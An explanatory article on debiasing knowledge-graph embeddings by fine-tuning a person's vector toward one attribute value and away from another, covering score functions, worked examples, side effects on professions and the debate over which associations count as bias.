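# Debiasing embeddings by fine-tuning one attribute up and another down: how it works and what it costs

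## Embeddings, score functions and how social bias enters them

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a machine-learning model learns in order to represent a word, a document, a person or something else. Search engines, recommender systems and language models use embeddings because computers can compare them quickly. Because the numbers are learned from data about the world, they reflect its patterns, including associations between professions and gender, religion or ethnicity. Debiasing is the attempt to weaken these associations. One method, the paired update, fine-tunes a trained embedding to increase its association with one value of an attribute (say, female) and decrease its association with another (male).

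Word embeddings are the simplest example of the problem. A model such as word2vec learns a vector for each word from a large body of text, placing words that appear in similar contexts close together. Differences between vectors also reflect meaning, so the difference from "he" to "she" is similar to the difference from "man" to "woman". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that a similar difference also links some occupations to others. Their title is one of the analogies they found in word2vec. Another paired "nurse" with "surgeon", which nine raters marked as biased and one as appropriate. According to *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), they combined several pairs, such as she–he and woman–man, into a single gender direction and measured a word's bias by how far its vector extends along that direction.

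That work is ten years old, but newer models than word2vec show the same pattern. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) tested the general text encoder MPNet and a model fine-tuned from it to match jobs with skills. Both associated occupations with gender on two benchmarks (p < 0.01), and on one of them the association was stronger in the job-matching model. Ordinary fine-tuning for a task does not by itself remove the association.

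### Triples and link prediction

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of two entities and the relation between them, as in (Marie Curie, profession, physicist). For *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, Das and Soni (2025) extracted 1.32 billion triples about 93 million entities from Wikidata, the free database that supports Wikipedia. A knowledge-graph embedding gives every entity and every relation its own vector. A score function turns a triple's three vectors into one number, which should be high if the triple is likely to be true.

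Even a graph of that size has gaps. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person whose city of birth is recorded but whose country of birth is missing. The country is easy to infer from the city. Nationality is harder to infer, since a person born in Athens is likely, but not certain, to be Greek. Filling such gaps is called link prediction. Given an incomplete triple such as (person, profession, ?), the model scores and ranks every candidate answer.

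The usual test is a ranking procedure that *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) adopted from earlier work. The procedure hides one end of a true triple, scores every entity in the graph as a replacement, and records the rank of the correct answer. The paper also proposed removing from the ranking any other answers that the data already list as true, so that a model isn't penalized for ranking "chemist" above "physicist" for Curie, who was both.

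Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of the reciprocals of these ranks. If the correct answers to three test queries rank first, fourth and tenth, the reciprocals are 1, 0.25 and 0.1, and the MRR is 1.35 / 3 = 0.45. A perfect model scores 1. MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the list. A drop from first place to second lowers a query's score by 0.5, compared with only 0.05 for a drop from tenth to twentieth. *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Mittal and colleagues, 2020) reports an MRR of 0.680 for an ordinary model on FB15K, a sample of about 15,000 entities from the knowledge graph Freebase.

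### Two score functions

Bordes and colleagues called their model TransE. It treats a relation as a step through space: start at the first entity, add the relation's vector, and for a true triple the result should lie near the second entity. They scored a triple by the distance that remained. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, who introduced the paired update as a way of measuring bias, kept the addition but replaced the distance with a dot product:

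g = (e1 + r)·e2

Here e1 and e2 are the vectors of the two entities and r is the vector of the relation. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so it is large when two vectors point the same way.

Multiplying out gives g = e1·e2 + r·e2, and the first term does not contain the relation. The dot product of a person's vector and the vector for "banker" therefore adds the same amount to the score of every triple that joins the two, whichever relation it uses. The model does not store facts about gender separately from facts about work.

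The other score function, ComplEx, comes from Trouillon and colleagues:

g = Re⟨e1, r, conj(e2)⟩

The vectors now consist of complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The angle brackets mean multiplying the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. "Conj" flips the sign of the imaginary parts of e2, and "Re" keeps only the real part of the total. In effect, the relation sets a weight for each coordinate, so a feature of a person can count heavily for one relation and hardly for another.

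The sign flip makes the score depend on the order of the two entities. *A Survey of Knowledge Graph Embedding and Their Applications* (2021) gives the example that New Delhi is the capital of India, which is false in reverse. If each vector has a single coordinate, with New Delhi as 1, India as i and "capital of" as i, the true triple scores 1 × i × (−i) = 1 and the reversed one scores i × i × 1 = −1. Without the flip, both would score −1.

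### How gender gets into a person's vector

Training starts from random vectors. Each step compares a true triple with false ones, made by swapping in random entities, and adjusts the vectors so that the true triple scores higher. In their 2019 experiments, Fisher and colleagues used vectors of 200 numbers and 1,000 false triples for every true one.

Suppose the true triple is (person1, gender, male) and the false ones include (person1, gender, female). With the dot-product version of TransE, the quickest way to raise the first score is to add some of the vector for "male" to person1's vector, and the quickest way to lower the second is to subtract some of the vector for "female". Together, these changes move person1's vector along the attribute direction, the line from one gender's vector to the other's. Fisher and colleagues see no harm in this step alone, since nobody objects to a model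 that can state a recorded gender. The problem is that person1 has only one vector, which the model also uses to score (person1, profession, banker).

Training also moves the vector for "banker". Each training step on a real banker pulls it towards that person's vector, and in the 2019 count, the bankers in Wikidata were 6,664 men and 280 women, or 96% men. The men's vectors share a male component, so the profession's vector acquires one too.

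A toy example with invented numbers shows the result. Each vector has two coordinates, the first for gender (male is positive) and the second for everything else. "Banker" is (0.6, 0.8) and the relation "profession" is (0.1, 0.2). A man at (0.5, 0.5) scores (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.92. A woman at (−0.5, 0.5), identical in every other respect, scores (−0.4 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.32. "Banker" will therefore tend to rank higher among the man's likely professions than among the woman's.

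### Why deleting the gender triples is not enough

Deleting every gender triple before training doesn't keep gender out of the embeddings, because a model can still learn a good deal about gender from other facts, such as a person's profession. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, built a graph of people from Wikidata in which gender and being a politician correlate at 0.46. By Sasaki's counts, 94% of the politicians whose gender is recorded as male or female are men, compared with 57% of the non-politicians.

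To measure how much information about these attributes survives deletion, Fisher and colleagues removed the triples for gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality from FB15K and trained TransE on the rest. They then trained a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the attribute from the embedding alone. The probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer, and the table gives its accuracy.

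| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest value | Probe, triples kept | Probe, triples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.767 | 0.990 | 0.853 |
| Religion | 0.292 | 0.552 | 0.402 |
| Ethnicity | 0.142 | 0.534 | 0.420 |
| Nationality | 0.594 | 0.799 | 0.690 |

Deletion removed about three-fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing for gender, but less than a third for ethnicity. Fisher and colleagues did not trace the cause in detail, but they suspect correlated relations. For example, the languages a person speaks can indicate nationality, and a profession dominated by one gender can indicate gender. Balancing the graph by hand is also difficult. There has been no female US president, so balancing that profession would require adding fictional women or deleting the men.

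In *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020) also found that gender remained in the embeddings after they removed the gender relations, in their case from DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia. Their probe did better on people with many links, which fits the idea that the information is spread over the whole record.

A model that refuses to answer questions about gender can still reveal it through its recommendations. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, simulated an attacker who sees only the films that a knowledge-graph model recommends to each user. The attacker inferred gender correctly for 71% of users from ten recommendations, on both a Yahoo Movies dataset and MovieLens, compared with 51% and 52% respectively from ten random films.

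### What counts as bias

So far "bias" has meant an association between gender and something else, but not every association is objectionable. Fisher and colleagues found "nun" among the most female professions in Wikidata and "baritone" among the most male. Hardly anyone would want to correct those, though many would want to correct "nurse" and "banker". They did not set a fixed list of professions that may vary with gender, because they considered the choice dependent on the user and the application. For debiasing, therefore, an association counts as bias when a sensitive attribute affects a prediction and whoever is responsible judges that it should not.

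Some researchers use "bias" to mean unequal accuracy instead. Das and Soni hid people's occupations in Wikidata data from 21 countries and regions, then measured how many a classifier could recover from the embeddings. It recovered 90% for men and 86% for women with TransE, and 90% and 81% with GeKC, a newer method. With CompGCN, there was no gap. A model could be equally accurate for men and women and still predict "banker" mostly for men.

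A disagreement about what an embedding is for underlies the definitions. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, describe it as factuality versus fairness. A graph that contains only male US presidents represents history accurately. A model that generalizes from it will predict that people of other genders cannot or will not become president, which is false under US law and underestimates those people. Kraft and Usbeck favor fairness and want predictions to be based on the world as it should be.

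The argument is strongest when the scores feed a decision about a living person, such as who sees a job advertisement, and weaker when the task is to fill in the lost profession of a nineteenth-century man. Gender affected who became a banker then, so a model that ignores it will probably guess worse. Sasaki's benchmark suggests that accuracy does suffer for this kind of data. In social networks and synthetic graphs, a careful choice of method could improve fairness without losing accuracy, but in knowledge graphs the trade-off between the two was clearer.

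One weakness of the appeal to facts is that the recorded data don't represent the world accurately. Kraft and Usbeck cite a count in which 70% of the people in Wikidata are male and 20% female, with gender missing for most of the rest. *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (Koren, 2025) likewise reports that roughly 20% of biographies there are of women. The most common occupation in Wikidata is researcher, a job that about 2% of people in the United States hold. A model that reproduces these proportions is reproducing decisions about who deserves an entry.

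Researchers still disagree about whether models should reflect real demographics or an egalitarian ideal. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) tested language and image models against 19 US statistics and derived a formal trade-off between factuality and fairness scores. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026) presents a benchmark that scores a model separately on an egalitarian "should-be" world and on the "as-is" world of real demographics. Measuring both makes the trade-off visible, but someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

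Three methods can reduce the influence of gender in embeddings. Fine-tuning adjusts the finished embedding in small steps, and the paired update is one form of it. Projection removes a vector's component along a chosen direction and needs no training. Retraining learns the embeddings again after changing the data or adding a fairness term to the training objective.

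## The paired update, step by step

Fisher and colleagues designed the paired update in 2019 to measure bias, not to remove it. They wanted to know how much a model's predictions about a person's profession depend on gender alone. They first compared a man with a woman, using the Wikidata vectors for Barack and Michelle Obama. The 20 professions that most favored him included "supervillain", and the 20 that most favored her included "military commander", although Wikidata listed 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones. Comparing Donald and Melania Trump produced almost entirely different lists. Two people differ in much more than gender, and each person's vector depends heavily on which facts Wikidata happens to hold about them.

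Fisher and colleagues compared each person with a copy whose vector they had moved slightly towards "male" and away from "female". Averaging over many men and women would not solve the problem, because more of the men really are military commanders. The average would mostly show that the model gives high scores to people's actual professions.

### The two formulas

The update starts from the attribute gap, the score for one attribute value minus the score for the other:

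m = g(e_j, r_g, e_a) − g(e_j, r_g, e_b)

Here e_j is the vector of person j, r_g is the vector of the relation "gender", and e_a and e_b are the vectors for "male" and "female". A positive gap means the model gives "male" a higher score than "female". Fisher and colleagues trained their models with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. Under a softmax, a gap of 1.2 makes "male" about 3.3 times as probable as "female", because e^1.2 ≈ 3.3.

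The second formula moves the person:

e_j′ = e_j + α ∂m/∂e_j

The gradient ∂m/∂e_j points in the direction in which a small change to e_j increases the gap fastest. The number α sets the step size, and Fisher and colleagues used 0.01 throughout. A positive α makes the person "more male" according to the model's scores. A negative α, or swapping the two attribute values, does the opposite.

The update changes only the person's vector. It does not change the vectors for "male", "female", the gender relation, any profession or any other person, nor does it change the training data or training procedure. An ordinary training step on a triple, by contrast, adjusts all three of its vectors.

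Fisher and colleagues describe the update as equivalent to one gradient step on two triples, (person, gender, male) and (person, gender, female). A training step on those triples would have the same direction but a different length. With a softmax over just these two options, a training step towards "male" would multiply the gradient by the probability the model gives to "female". That factor is 0.23 at a gap of 1.2, and it shrinks as the gap widens. The paired update has no such factor, so its steps don't automatically get smaller.

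### From measuring to debiasing

After each update, Fisher and colleagues recorded how much each profession's score had changed and used the average change as their measure of bias. Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, called this measure translational likelihood and applied it to four kinds of embedding. Das, Guda and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity matters*, applied it to Wikidata entries from 13 countries and regions.

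Fisher and colleagues ended their paper by calling for methods to debias knowledge-graph embeddings, but they didn't suggest using their own update to do it. Chuang, Lai and colleagues used it for that purpose in *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs* (2022). They wanted to compare their own method with an existing fine-tuning method, so they adjusted trained TransE embeddings according to the difference between the male and female scores and called this baseline Social-KGE. A journal version of their paper, *Fair-RGNN*, followed in 2025.

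To measure bias, Fisher and colleagues pushed everyone in the same direction by the same amount. Debiasing needs a different procedure because it has to push men and women in opposite directions, and each person by a different amount.

### The direction of the step

In the dot-product version of TransE, the score for "male" is (e_j + r_g)·e_a and the score for "female" is (e_j + r_g)·e_b. Subtracting one from the other gives

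m = (e_j + r_g)·(e_a − e_b)

The person's vector appears only once, multiplied by e_a − e_b, so the gradient is

∂m/∂e_j = e_a − e_b

This is the attribute direction. It contains neither e_j nor r_g, so it is the same for every person and does not change as the person's embedding moves. A hundred steps of 0.01 therefore have the same effect as a single step of 1. One subtraction gives the direction for everyone in the graph, so no optimizer is needed.

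The formula also shows why the update uses a pair of values. The vectors for "male" and "female" probably share a component, since both answer the same question. Suppose they are (1, 0.4) and (−1, 0.4). Moving a person's embedding towards "male" alone would add a multiple of (1, 0.4), which raises the second coordinate even though it doesn't distinguish the genders. The paired update instead adds a multiple of the difference between the two vectors, (2, 0), in which the shared component cancels.

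ComplEx looks more complicated but behaves in the same way. Trouillon and colleagues write its score out as four sums of ordinary real-number products. Each product contains the real or the imaginary part of the person's vector exactly once, with no squares, so the score is linear in that vector. Working through the gap coordinate by coordinate gives this gradient for coordinate k:

conj(r_k) × (a_k − b_k)

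where r_k, a_k and b_k are the k-th coordinates of the gender relation, "male" and "female". The direction is again the same for every person. Unlike in TransE, it depends on the relation, and a coordinate that counts for little in the gender relation hardly moves.

Fisher and colleagues note that with TransE the result does not depend on α, because the score is linear. More precisely, doubling α doubles every change in score, so the ranking of professions stays the same. The same is true of ComplEx.

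### How far to move

Fisher and colleagues used the update to measure bias, which requires no stopping point, and they did not give one. For debiasing, a natural choice is the point at which "male" and "female" score equally. The formula below for that point is derived from their published formulas, but they did not report it themselves.

In the dot-product version of TransE, a step of size α changes the gap by α‖e_a − e_b‖², where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The new gap is therefore m + α‖e_a − e_b‖², and it is zero when

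α* = −m / ‖e_a − e_b‖²

For ComplEx, the squared length of its own gradient replaces the denominator.

In a two-dimensional example, let "male" be (1, 0), "female" be (−1, 0), the gender relation be (0, 0) and the person be (0.6, 0.5). The male score is 0.6 and the female score is −0.6, so m = 1.2. The attribute direction is (2, 0), with a squared length of 4, so α* = −1.2 / 4 = −0.3. The new vector is (0.6, 0.5) − 0.3 × (2, 0) = (0, 0.5). The first coordinate, which carried the gender, is now zero, and the second is unchanged.

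| Step size α | New vector | New gap m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.62, 0.5) | 1.24 | Slightly more male, as in the original measurement |
| −0.15 | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.6 | Half the gap remains |
| −0.3 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | Equal scores |
| −0.6 | (−0.6, 0.5) | −1.2 | The gap is as large as before, in favor of "female" |

A step shorter than α* leaves some of the original association in place, which a user may want if the association is partly legitimate. A longer step reverses the association, and a step of twice α* makes it as strong in the opposite direction as it was originally.

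The right step also differs from person to person. A woman at (−0.6, 0.5) has a gap of −1.2 and needs α = +0.3. Applying −0.3 to everyone would bring the man's gap to zero but move her to (−1.2, 0.5), with a gap of −2.4, leaving the two as far apart as before. The measurement requires only a uniform push, which shifts the whole population without reducing any difference within it.

With a separate α* for each person, everyone ends up with the same component along the attribute direction. In the example that component is zero, so the update does the same thing as a projection. If the gender relation is not zero, the shared endpoint can lie elsewhere on the line. Any shared endpoint would remove the differences between people in this direction. The only additional effect of a gap of zero is that the model no longer scores either answer higher when predicting a person's gender.

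That is also a drawback, because the model could previously be used to retrieve a person's recorded gender, and now the genders score equally. An application that must still answer questions about gender could keep both vectors for each person, using the original for those questions and the updated one for questions about work.

A fixed step size is also a problem because score functions use different scales. On FB15K-237, a version of the Freebase sample without inverse relations, Keidar and colleagues obtained an overall gender score of 1.566 with TransE, 0.208 with DistMult (a real-number relative of ComplEx), 0.047 with ComplEx and 0.010 with RotatE. These scores do not show that TransE is over 150 times as biased as RotatE. The order of the attributes also changed. Among gender, languages and nationality, gender scored highest with TransE and DistMult, while languages scored highest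 with ComplEx and RotatE. Kraft and Usbeck therefore advise using the measure only to compare biases within one kind of embedding. Stopping when the gap reaches zero avoids the problem, since zero means a tie on any scale.

### When the direction changes along the way

The derivation depends on the score being linear in the person's vector. This isn't true of the original TransE (Bordes and colleagues) or *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019), because both score a triple by distance. RotatE uses complex numbers, and a relation rotates each coordinate of the first entity's vector by some angle. The score is higher the closer the result is to the second entity's vector. The rotation is linear, but the distance makes the score nonlinear, so the person's vector follows a curved path as it is updated.

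The worked example can be treated as a RotatE model with a single complex coordinate. "Male" is 1, "female" is −1, the person is 0.6 + 0.5i, and the gender relation applies no rotation. The person is 0.64 from "male" and 1.68 from "female", so the gap is 1.04. The gradient of this gap, written as a pair of real numbers, is (1.58, −0.48). It is not parallel to the line between "male" and "female", and it would differ at another starting point.

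One step long enough to close the gap takes the person to (0, 0.68). This makes the scores equal but also raises the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with gender here, from 0.5 to 0.68. Taking many tiny steps and recalculating the gradient each time ends at about (0, 0.58), which cuts the unwanted movement by more than half.

Fisher and colleagues also argue for a small α when the score function is not linear, so that the altered vector stays near the vectors of real people in the graph. Training fitted the score function to those vectors, so a score computed far from them may carry little information about any person.

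Small steps don't help with every distance. Das and colleagues used a version of TransE with the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Each coordinate of its gradient can only be 2, −2 or 0. It is 0 wherever the person plus the relation vector does not lie between "male" and "female" on that coordinate. A person at (1.5, 0.5) in the example has a gap of 2 and a gradient of (0, 0), so no step of any size will move that person. A real embedding has many more coordinates (Das and colleagues used 100), and people will usually lie between the two values on some of them. But those coordinates vary from person to person, so there is no common attribute direction.

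With the squared straight-line distance, the gap between the two scores is linear again, because the squared length of the person's vector appears in both and cancels in the subtraction. In TransE, the gap's gradient is then 2(e_a − e_b). Whether one step is enough therefore depends on the distance the software uses, so it is worth checking this before applying the update to TransE or any other distance-based model.

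### From two values to many

Religion, ethnicity and nationality have many values, and a person may have none, one or several of them. Fisher and colleagues mostly chose two at a time, such as Catholic and Islam, or the United Kingdom and the United States. They also described an extension that compares one value with all the others by replacing the second score in the attribute gap with the others' average score. In the dot-product version of TransE, the average of the other values' vectors then replaces e_b in both the gradient and the formula for α*.

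They warn that the result depends heavily on which values are averaged and how they are weighted. Some nationalities have few people, so their vectors are noisy. A plain average would give each of them as much influence as the United States, which has about 390,000 entities in Wikidata.

Another problem is that a score can equal the average of the others without equaling any one of them. Suppose there are three nationalities, A at (1, 0), B at (−1, 0) and C at (0, 1), and the relation vector is again (0, 0). For the person at (0.6, 0.5), the scores are 0.6, −0.6 and 0.5, so A scores 0.1 higher than C. Closing the gap between A and the average of B and C moves the person to (0.21, 0.63), and the scores become 0.21, −0.21 and 0.63. A now matches the average of the other two, as intended, but C scores 0.42 higher than A.

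To make all the scores equal, the update has to work along several directions, up to one fewer than the number of values. In this example, only the vector (0, 0) gives a three-way tie, and it removes all the information the model had learned about the person. Fisher and colleagues note that nationality has many hundreds of values, more than the 200 numbers in their vectors. In the worst case, equalizing them all would leave no room for other differences between people. Real nationality vectors probably overlap enough to avoid that extreme, but equalizing more values still leaves less room for those differences.

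Keidar and colleagues measured bias differently, calculating it for each value separately and then averaging the results. This gives one number for an attribute such as nationality, but their formula keeps the signs, so a profession biased toward one nationality and against another can appear neutral. The average also doesn't provide a direction in which to move anyone's embedding.

Treating gender as a pair has limits. In their survey of bias in knowledge graphs, Kraft and Usbeck found that all the bias measures for embeddings used binary gender. Under 1% of the people in Wikidata have a recorded gender that is neither male nor female, and many more have none recorded. The update can still be calculated for all of them because it needs only a vector, not a label, but it places each of them on a line between "male" and "female". For a non-binary person, α* makes the "male" and "female" scores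 equal but doesn't control the "non-binary" score, which could remain the highest of the three.

People who have both values pose a similar difficulty. Someone with British and American nationality may score highly on each, so the gap is close to zero and the update does almost nothing, even though the vector contains plenty of information about nationality. Fisher and colleagues attribute the problem of fixed labels to the structure of knowledge graphs and argue that any measure of bias will inherit it. That is fair for the labels, but the method itself reduces an attribute to the difference between two scores, and better records would not change that.

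## What else the update changes: professions and other relations

The paired update moves a person's whole vector, which the model uses to score every fact about the person. Closing the attribute gap for gender therefore also changes the person's scores for professions, languages and much else. Debiasing is meant to cause some of these changes, but others are harmful.

### The side-effect formula

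Take any triple that links person j to a tail t (the second entity in the triple) through a relation r. In the dot-product version of TransE, its score is (e_j + r)·t. The update adds α(e_a − e_b) to e_j and leaves r and t as they were, so subtracting the old score from the new one gives

change in score = α(e_a − e_b)·t

For a step of a given size, the change in a triple's score depends only on how far the tail's vector extends along the attribute direction. The score for "banker" therefore changes by the same amount for everyone, and the score for "France" changes by the same amount whether the triple is about nationality or place of death.

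In the worked example, "male" was at (1, 0), "female" was at (−1, 0), and a step of α* = −0.3 moved a man from (0.6, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). A woman at (−0.6, 0.5) would need a step of +0.3 and would end at the same point. The table shows how four tails score before and after the update if the vectors for the other relations are (0, 0).

| Tail | Man before | Woman before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
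| Banker (0.4, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Nurse (−0.5, 0.7) | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Baritone (0.9, 0.1) | 0.59 | −0.49 | 0.05 |
| French speaker (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As intended, the update narrows the gap between the man's scores for "banker" and "nurse" from 0.59 to 0.05. His score for "French speaker" doesn't change, because that vector has no component along the attribute direction. But his score for "baritone" falls more than his score for "banker", and a woman now scores as high as a man for "baritone". If the man is a baritone, the correct answer falls from second to third among the three professions, and the reciprocal rank for that query drops from 0.5 to 0.33.

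No choice of α avoids this, because α multiplies all the changes equally. Scoring "baritone" with the man's original vector and the other professions with his updated one doesn't work well either. "Baritone" would then rank first, with 0.59 against 0.40 for "banker", although "banker" originally ranked first.

The person can also be the tail of a triple, as in (child, father, person). The change is then α(e_h + r)·(e_a − e_b), where e_h is the vector of the first entity, here the child. Unlike before, the change depends on the relation r. Suppose the vector for "father" is (0.5, 0), with a male component because fathers are men, and the child is at (0, 0.5). The man's score as the child's father falls from 0.55 to 0.25, which a check of professions alone would miss.

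ComplEx gives a more selective result. If s is the relation in the other triple, the score changes by

α Re Σ conj(r_k) × (a_k − b_k) × s_k × conj(t_k)

where r_k belongs to the gender relation and the sum runs over all coordinates k. A coordinate contributes only if both relations give it weight. If gender depended on one set of coordinates and languages on another, the update would leave every language score alone, even for a language whose vector had a male component. Nothing in ordinary training guarantees such a separation, however, and professions and gender do overlap in practice.

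### Professions in Wikidata and Freebase

Fisher and colleagues measured the average side effect on each profession by moving everyone in a TransE embedding of Wikidata one step of 0.01 towards "male". They then reversed the two genders to find the most female professions. Their rankings exclude professions with fewer than 20 people, whose vectors are noisy. The table shows some of their results, with a minus sign marking professions from the female list.

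| Profession | Men in Wikidata | Women in Wikidata | Change for a step towards "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baritone | 44 | 0 | +0.132 |
| Banker | 6,664 | 280 | +0.121 |
| Engineer | 27,333 | 1,124 | +0.103 |
| Priest | 21,781 | 270 | +0.089 |
| Nurse | 212 | 1,896 | −0.108 |
| Activist | 1,344 | 2,102 | −0.110 |
| Homekeeper | 1 | 322 | −0.120 |
| Nun | 8 | 1,754 | −0.174 |

According to the side-effect formula, everyone's score changes by the same amount in TransE, so the averaging was unnecessary. The ratios in the table also hold for a step of any size. Debiasing lowers a man's "baritone" score by about 9% more than his "banker" score, and it lowers a woman's "nun" score 1.6 times as much as her "nurse" score. The problem in the toy example therefore also occurs in a real embedding.

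The changes broadly follow the numbers of men and women in each profession, but not exactly. Priests are more heavily male than bankers, yet "banker" moves further. "Activist" moves slightly more than "nurse", although 61% of activists and 90% of nurses are women. Fisher and colleagues say that the many connections in a graph make such cases hard to diagnose. One possible cause is that the dot product grows with the length of a vector. If two professions' vectors point in the same direction and one is twice as long, its score will change twice as much.

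The formula also explains why comparing Barack Obama with Michelle Obama failed. The gap between two people's scores for a profession is the dot product of the profession's vector and the difference between their vectors. Gender is only one direction in that 200-dimensional space, so the gap also reflects other differences between the two people.

Fisher and colleagues repeated the experiment with ComplEx on FB3M, a sample of Freebase, because training ComplEx on all of Wikidata would have taken too many resources. Here "nun" scored 0.167 and "nurse" 0.152 in the female direction, while "trumpeter" scored 0.161 in the male direction. They also trained TransE on FB3M. The two models' lists of the 20 most female professions share 12 entries, and their male lists share four.

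The same method works for other attributes, such as religion. Moving people in Wikidata from Catholicism towards Islam raised the score for "terrorist" by 0.066 and the score for "imam" by 0.207. Reversing that step would weaken the harmful stereotype, but it would lower the score for "imam" about three times as much, even though imams are Muslim by definition.

For ethnicity, Fisher and colleagues highlight the profession "publisher". Wikidata listed 16 Jewish and 18 African American publishers, yet a step from African American towards Jewish raised the score by 0.122. By their figures, Wikidata labeled 1,588 people as Jewish and 16,280 as African American, so publishers made up 1.0% of the first group and 0.11% of the second, which is consistent with the direction of the score change. They present this as a bias that a simple count would miss, but a count adjusted for group size would find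 it.

"Restaurateur" is a better example of a real disagreement. Wikidata had one Jewish restaurateur and 21 African American ones, which makes the profession about twice as common among African Americans. The step towards Jewish still raised its score by 0.089. With only one Jewish restaurateur in the data, the disagreement may be noise, but the update would act on it anyway.

### Who decides which associations may change

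Fisher and colleagues left this choice to the user. Janowicz, Yan and colleagues had already shown in *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs* (2018) why the data can't determine it. They extracted all the popes, US five-star generals and US presidents from DBpedia and ran a program that searches a graph for general rules. The program inferred with high confidence that the members of all three groups are male.

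The rules that popes, five-star generals and US presidents are men all fit the data, but for different reasons. Popes are male by definition. The US no longer uses the rank of five-star general, so the rule is true of everyone who held it and will never apply to anyone new. All the presidents have been men too, but a system that suggests only men can be president contradicts what most people now believe. In an embedding, all three vectors would probably have a large male component, and the update would treat them alike. Someone has to supply the reasons, because the vectors don't contain them.

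Janowicz and colleagues add that debiasing "is not a neutral task", because it depends on social norms that differ between countries. They worry that the same methods could be used for censorship. The paired update makes this easy, because it works on any two values of any attribute and needs no new data.

Keidar and colleagues wanted to reduce this risk by measuring bias across many relations before anyone chooses what to correct, because people who choose by intuition may overlook less obvious relations, such as ZIP codes or given names. They trained classifiers to predict professions from embeddings of Wikidata5m, a large sample of Wikidata, and measured how much the predictions differed between people with different values of each relation. The position someone plays on a sports team had by far the largest effect, at 1.11 to 1.26 depending on the embedding, compared with 0.51 to 0.63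 for given names.

Even so, Keidar and colleagues suggest leaving the sports position alone and correcting for the given name. A footballer's position is part of the job, while a name should not normally affect anyone's occupation. The numbers helped them notice the names, but they based the decision on an argument about relevance.

They also think the answer depends on the application. A medical system may need gender for a correct diagnosis, while a system that answers questions about historical figures should not have gender biases. The medical example is convincing, but the historical one is less so because gender did restrict which jobs those people could hold.

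### How reliable the measurements are

Anyone with a trained embedding can calculate an update's side effects exactly, using one dot product per tail. A bias found in one embedding may not appear in another.

Keidar and colleagues' update-based scores ranked the attributes differently in different embeddings, and a second measure gives more reason to doubt those rankings. They calculated how much a classifier's predictions of profession differed between groups in FB15K-237. Of the three attributes, nationality had the largest difference and gender the smallest in all four embeddings. Yet gender had the highest update-based score in TransE and DistMult, so someone deciding what to debias could reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure. The second measure is also doubtful, because the classifier chose the right one of six categories only about half the time.

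The lists of professions suggest that the quality of the embedding matters. "Model" and "pin-up model" were among the five most female professions in TransE, DistMult and RotatE. ComplEx's list had neither, but it included "Prime Minister of Canada", an office only one woman had held. This ComplEx model was also poor at link prediction, putting the correct answer in its top ten for 18% of test queries, compared with 42% for TransE and 45% for RotatE. Its odd list may be due more to weak training than to ComplEx itself.

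Das and colleagues tested the measure more thoroughly in 2023. They trained TransE and ComplEx on 22 million Wikidata triples about people from 13 countries and regions, then ranked each country's occupations by how much the update changed their scores. For the US, the UK and Germany, the TransE and ComplEx top 20 lists had no occupations in common for either gender.

To compare longer lists, they divided the number of shared occupations by the number of different occupations across both lists. For the top 80 in the US, the result was 0.01 for male occupations and 0.05 for female ones. Two random lists of 80 from the 1,886 US occupations would score about 0.02. Kenya has only 100 occupations in the data, so random lists of 80 would score about 0.67, and the actual results were 0.70 for male occupations and 0.63 for female ones. In both countries, the two models agreed about as much as chance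 would predict.

This result is much worse than the 12 shared female professions in the FB3M lists. Differences in setup could explain it. Fisher and colleagues used the dot product for both models and excluded professions with fewer than 20 people. Das and colleagues used the L1 distance for TransE and kept any occupation with at least one man and one woman. A vector learned from two people is mostly noise, and professions with noisy vectors can easily reach the top of a ranking. Excluding rare professions therefore seems a sensible precaution, although neither study tested its effect separately.

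Das and colleagues also compared the embeddings with the data. They ranked occupations by the share of men who hold each one minus the share of women who do. For the top 20, they averaged how much the reciprocal of each occupation's rank fell in the embedding's list. The largest possible average is about 0.18, which would mean that all 20 had dropped far down the list. TransE reached 0.18 for male occupations in the US and Germany, and most other results were above 0.1.

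They conclude that the embedding algorithms introduce biases of their own. That may be true, but the two rankings also measure different things. A difference in shares gives more weight to common occupations such as footballer and politician, and very little to a rare one such as nun. The update-based score isn't weighted by how common an occupation is. *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased* reports a smaller shift for a single profession. In its Wikidata sample, 80% of politicians were men, and men made up about 84% of the 100 people TransE ranked as most likely to be politicians.

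The differences between countries in the ComplEx lists reveal little about how gender bias varies around the world. ComplEx ranked "sitarist" highly for India and "Islamic jurist" for Arabia, and its lists varied more from country to country than those of TransE. But all the countries shared one embedding, and in ComplEx the change in a profession's score doesn't depend on the person, so by the formula "sitarist" would get the same score in every country. The lists can therefore differ only because each country's data contains different occupations.

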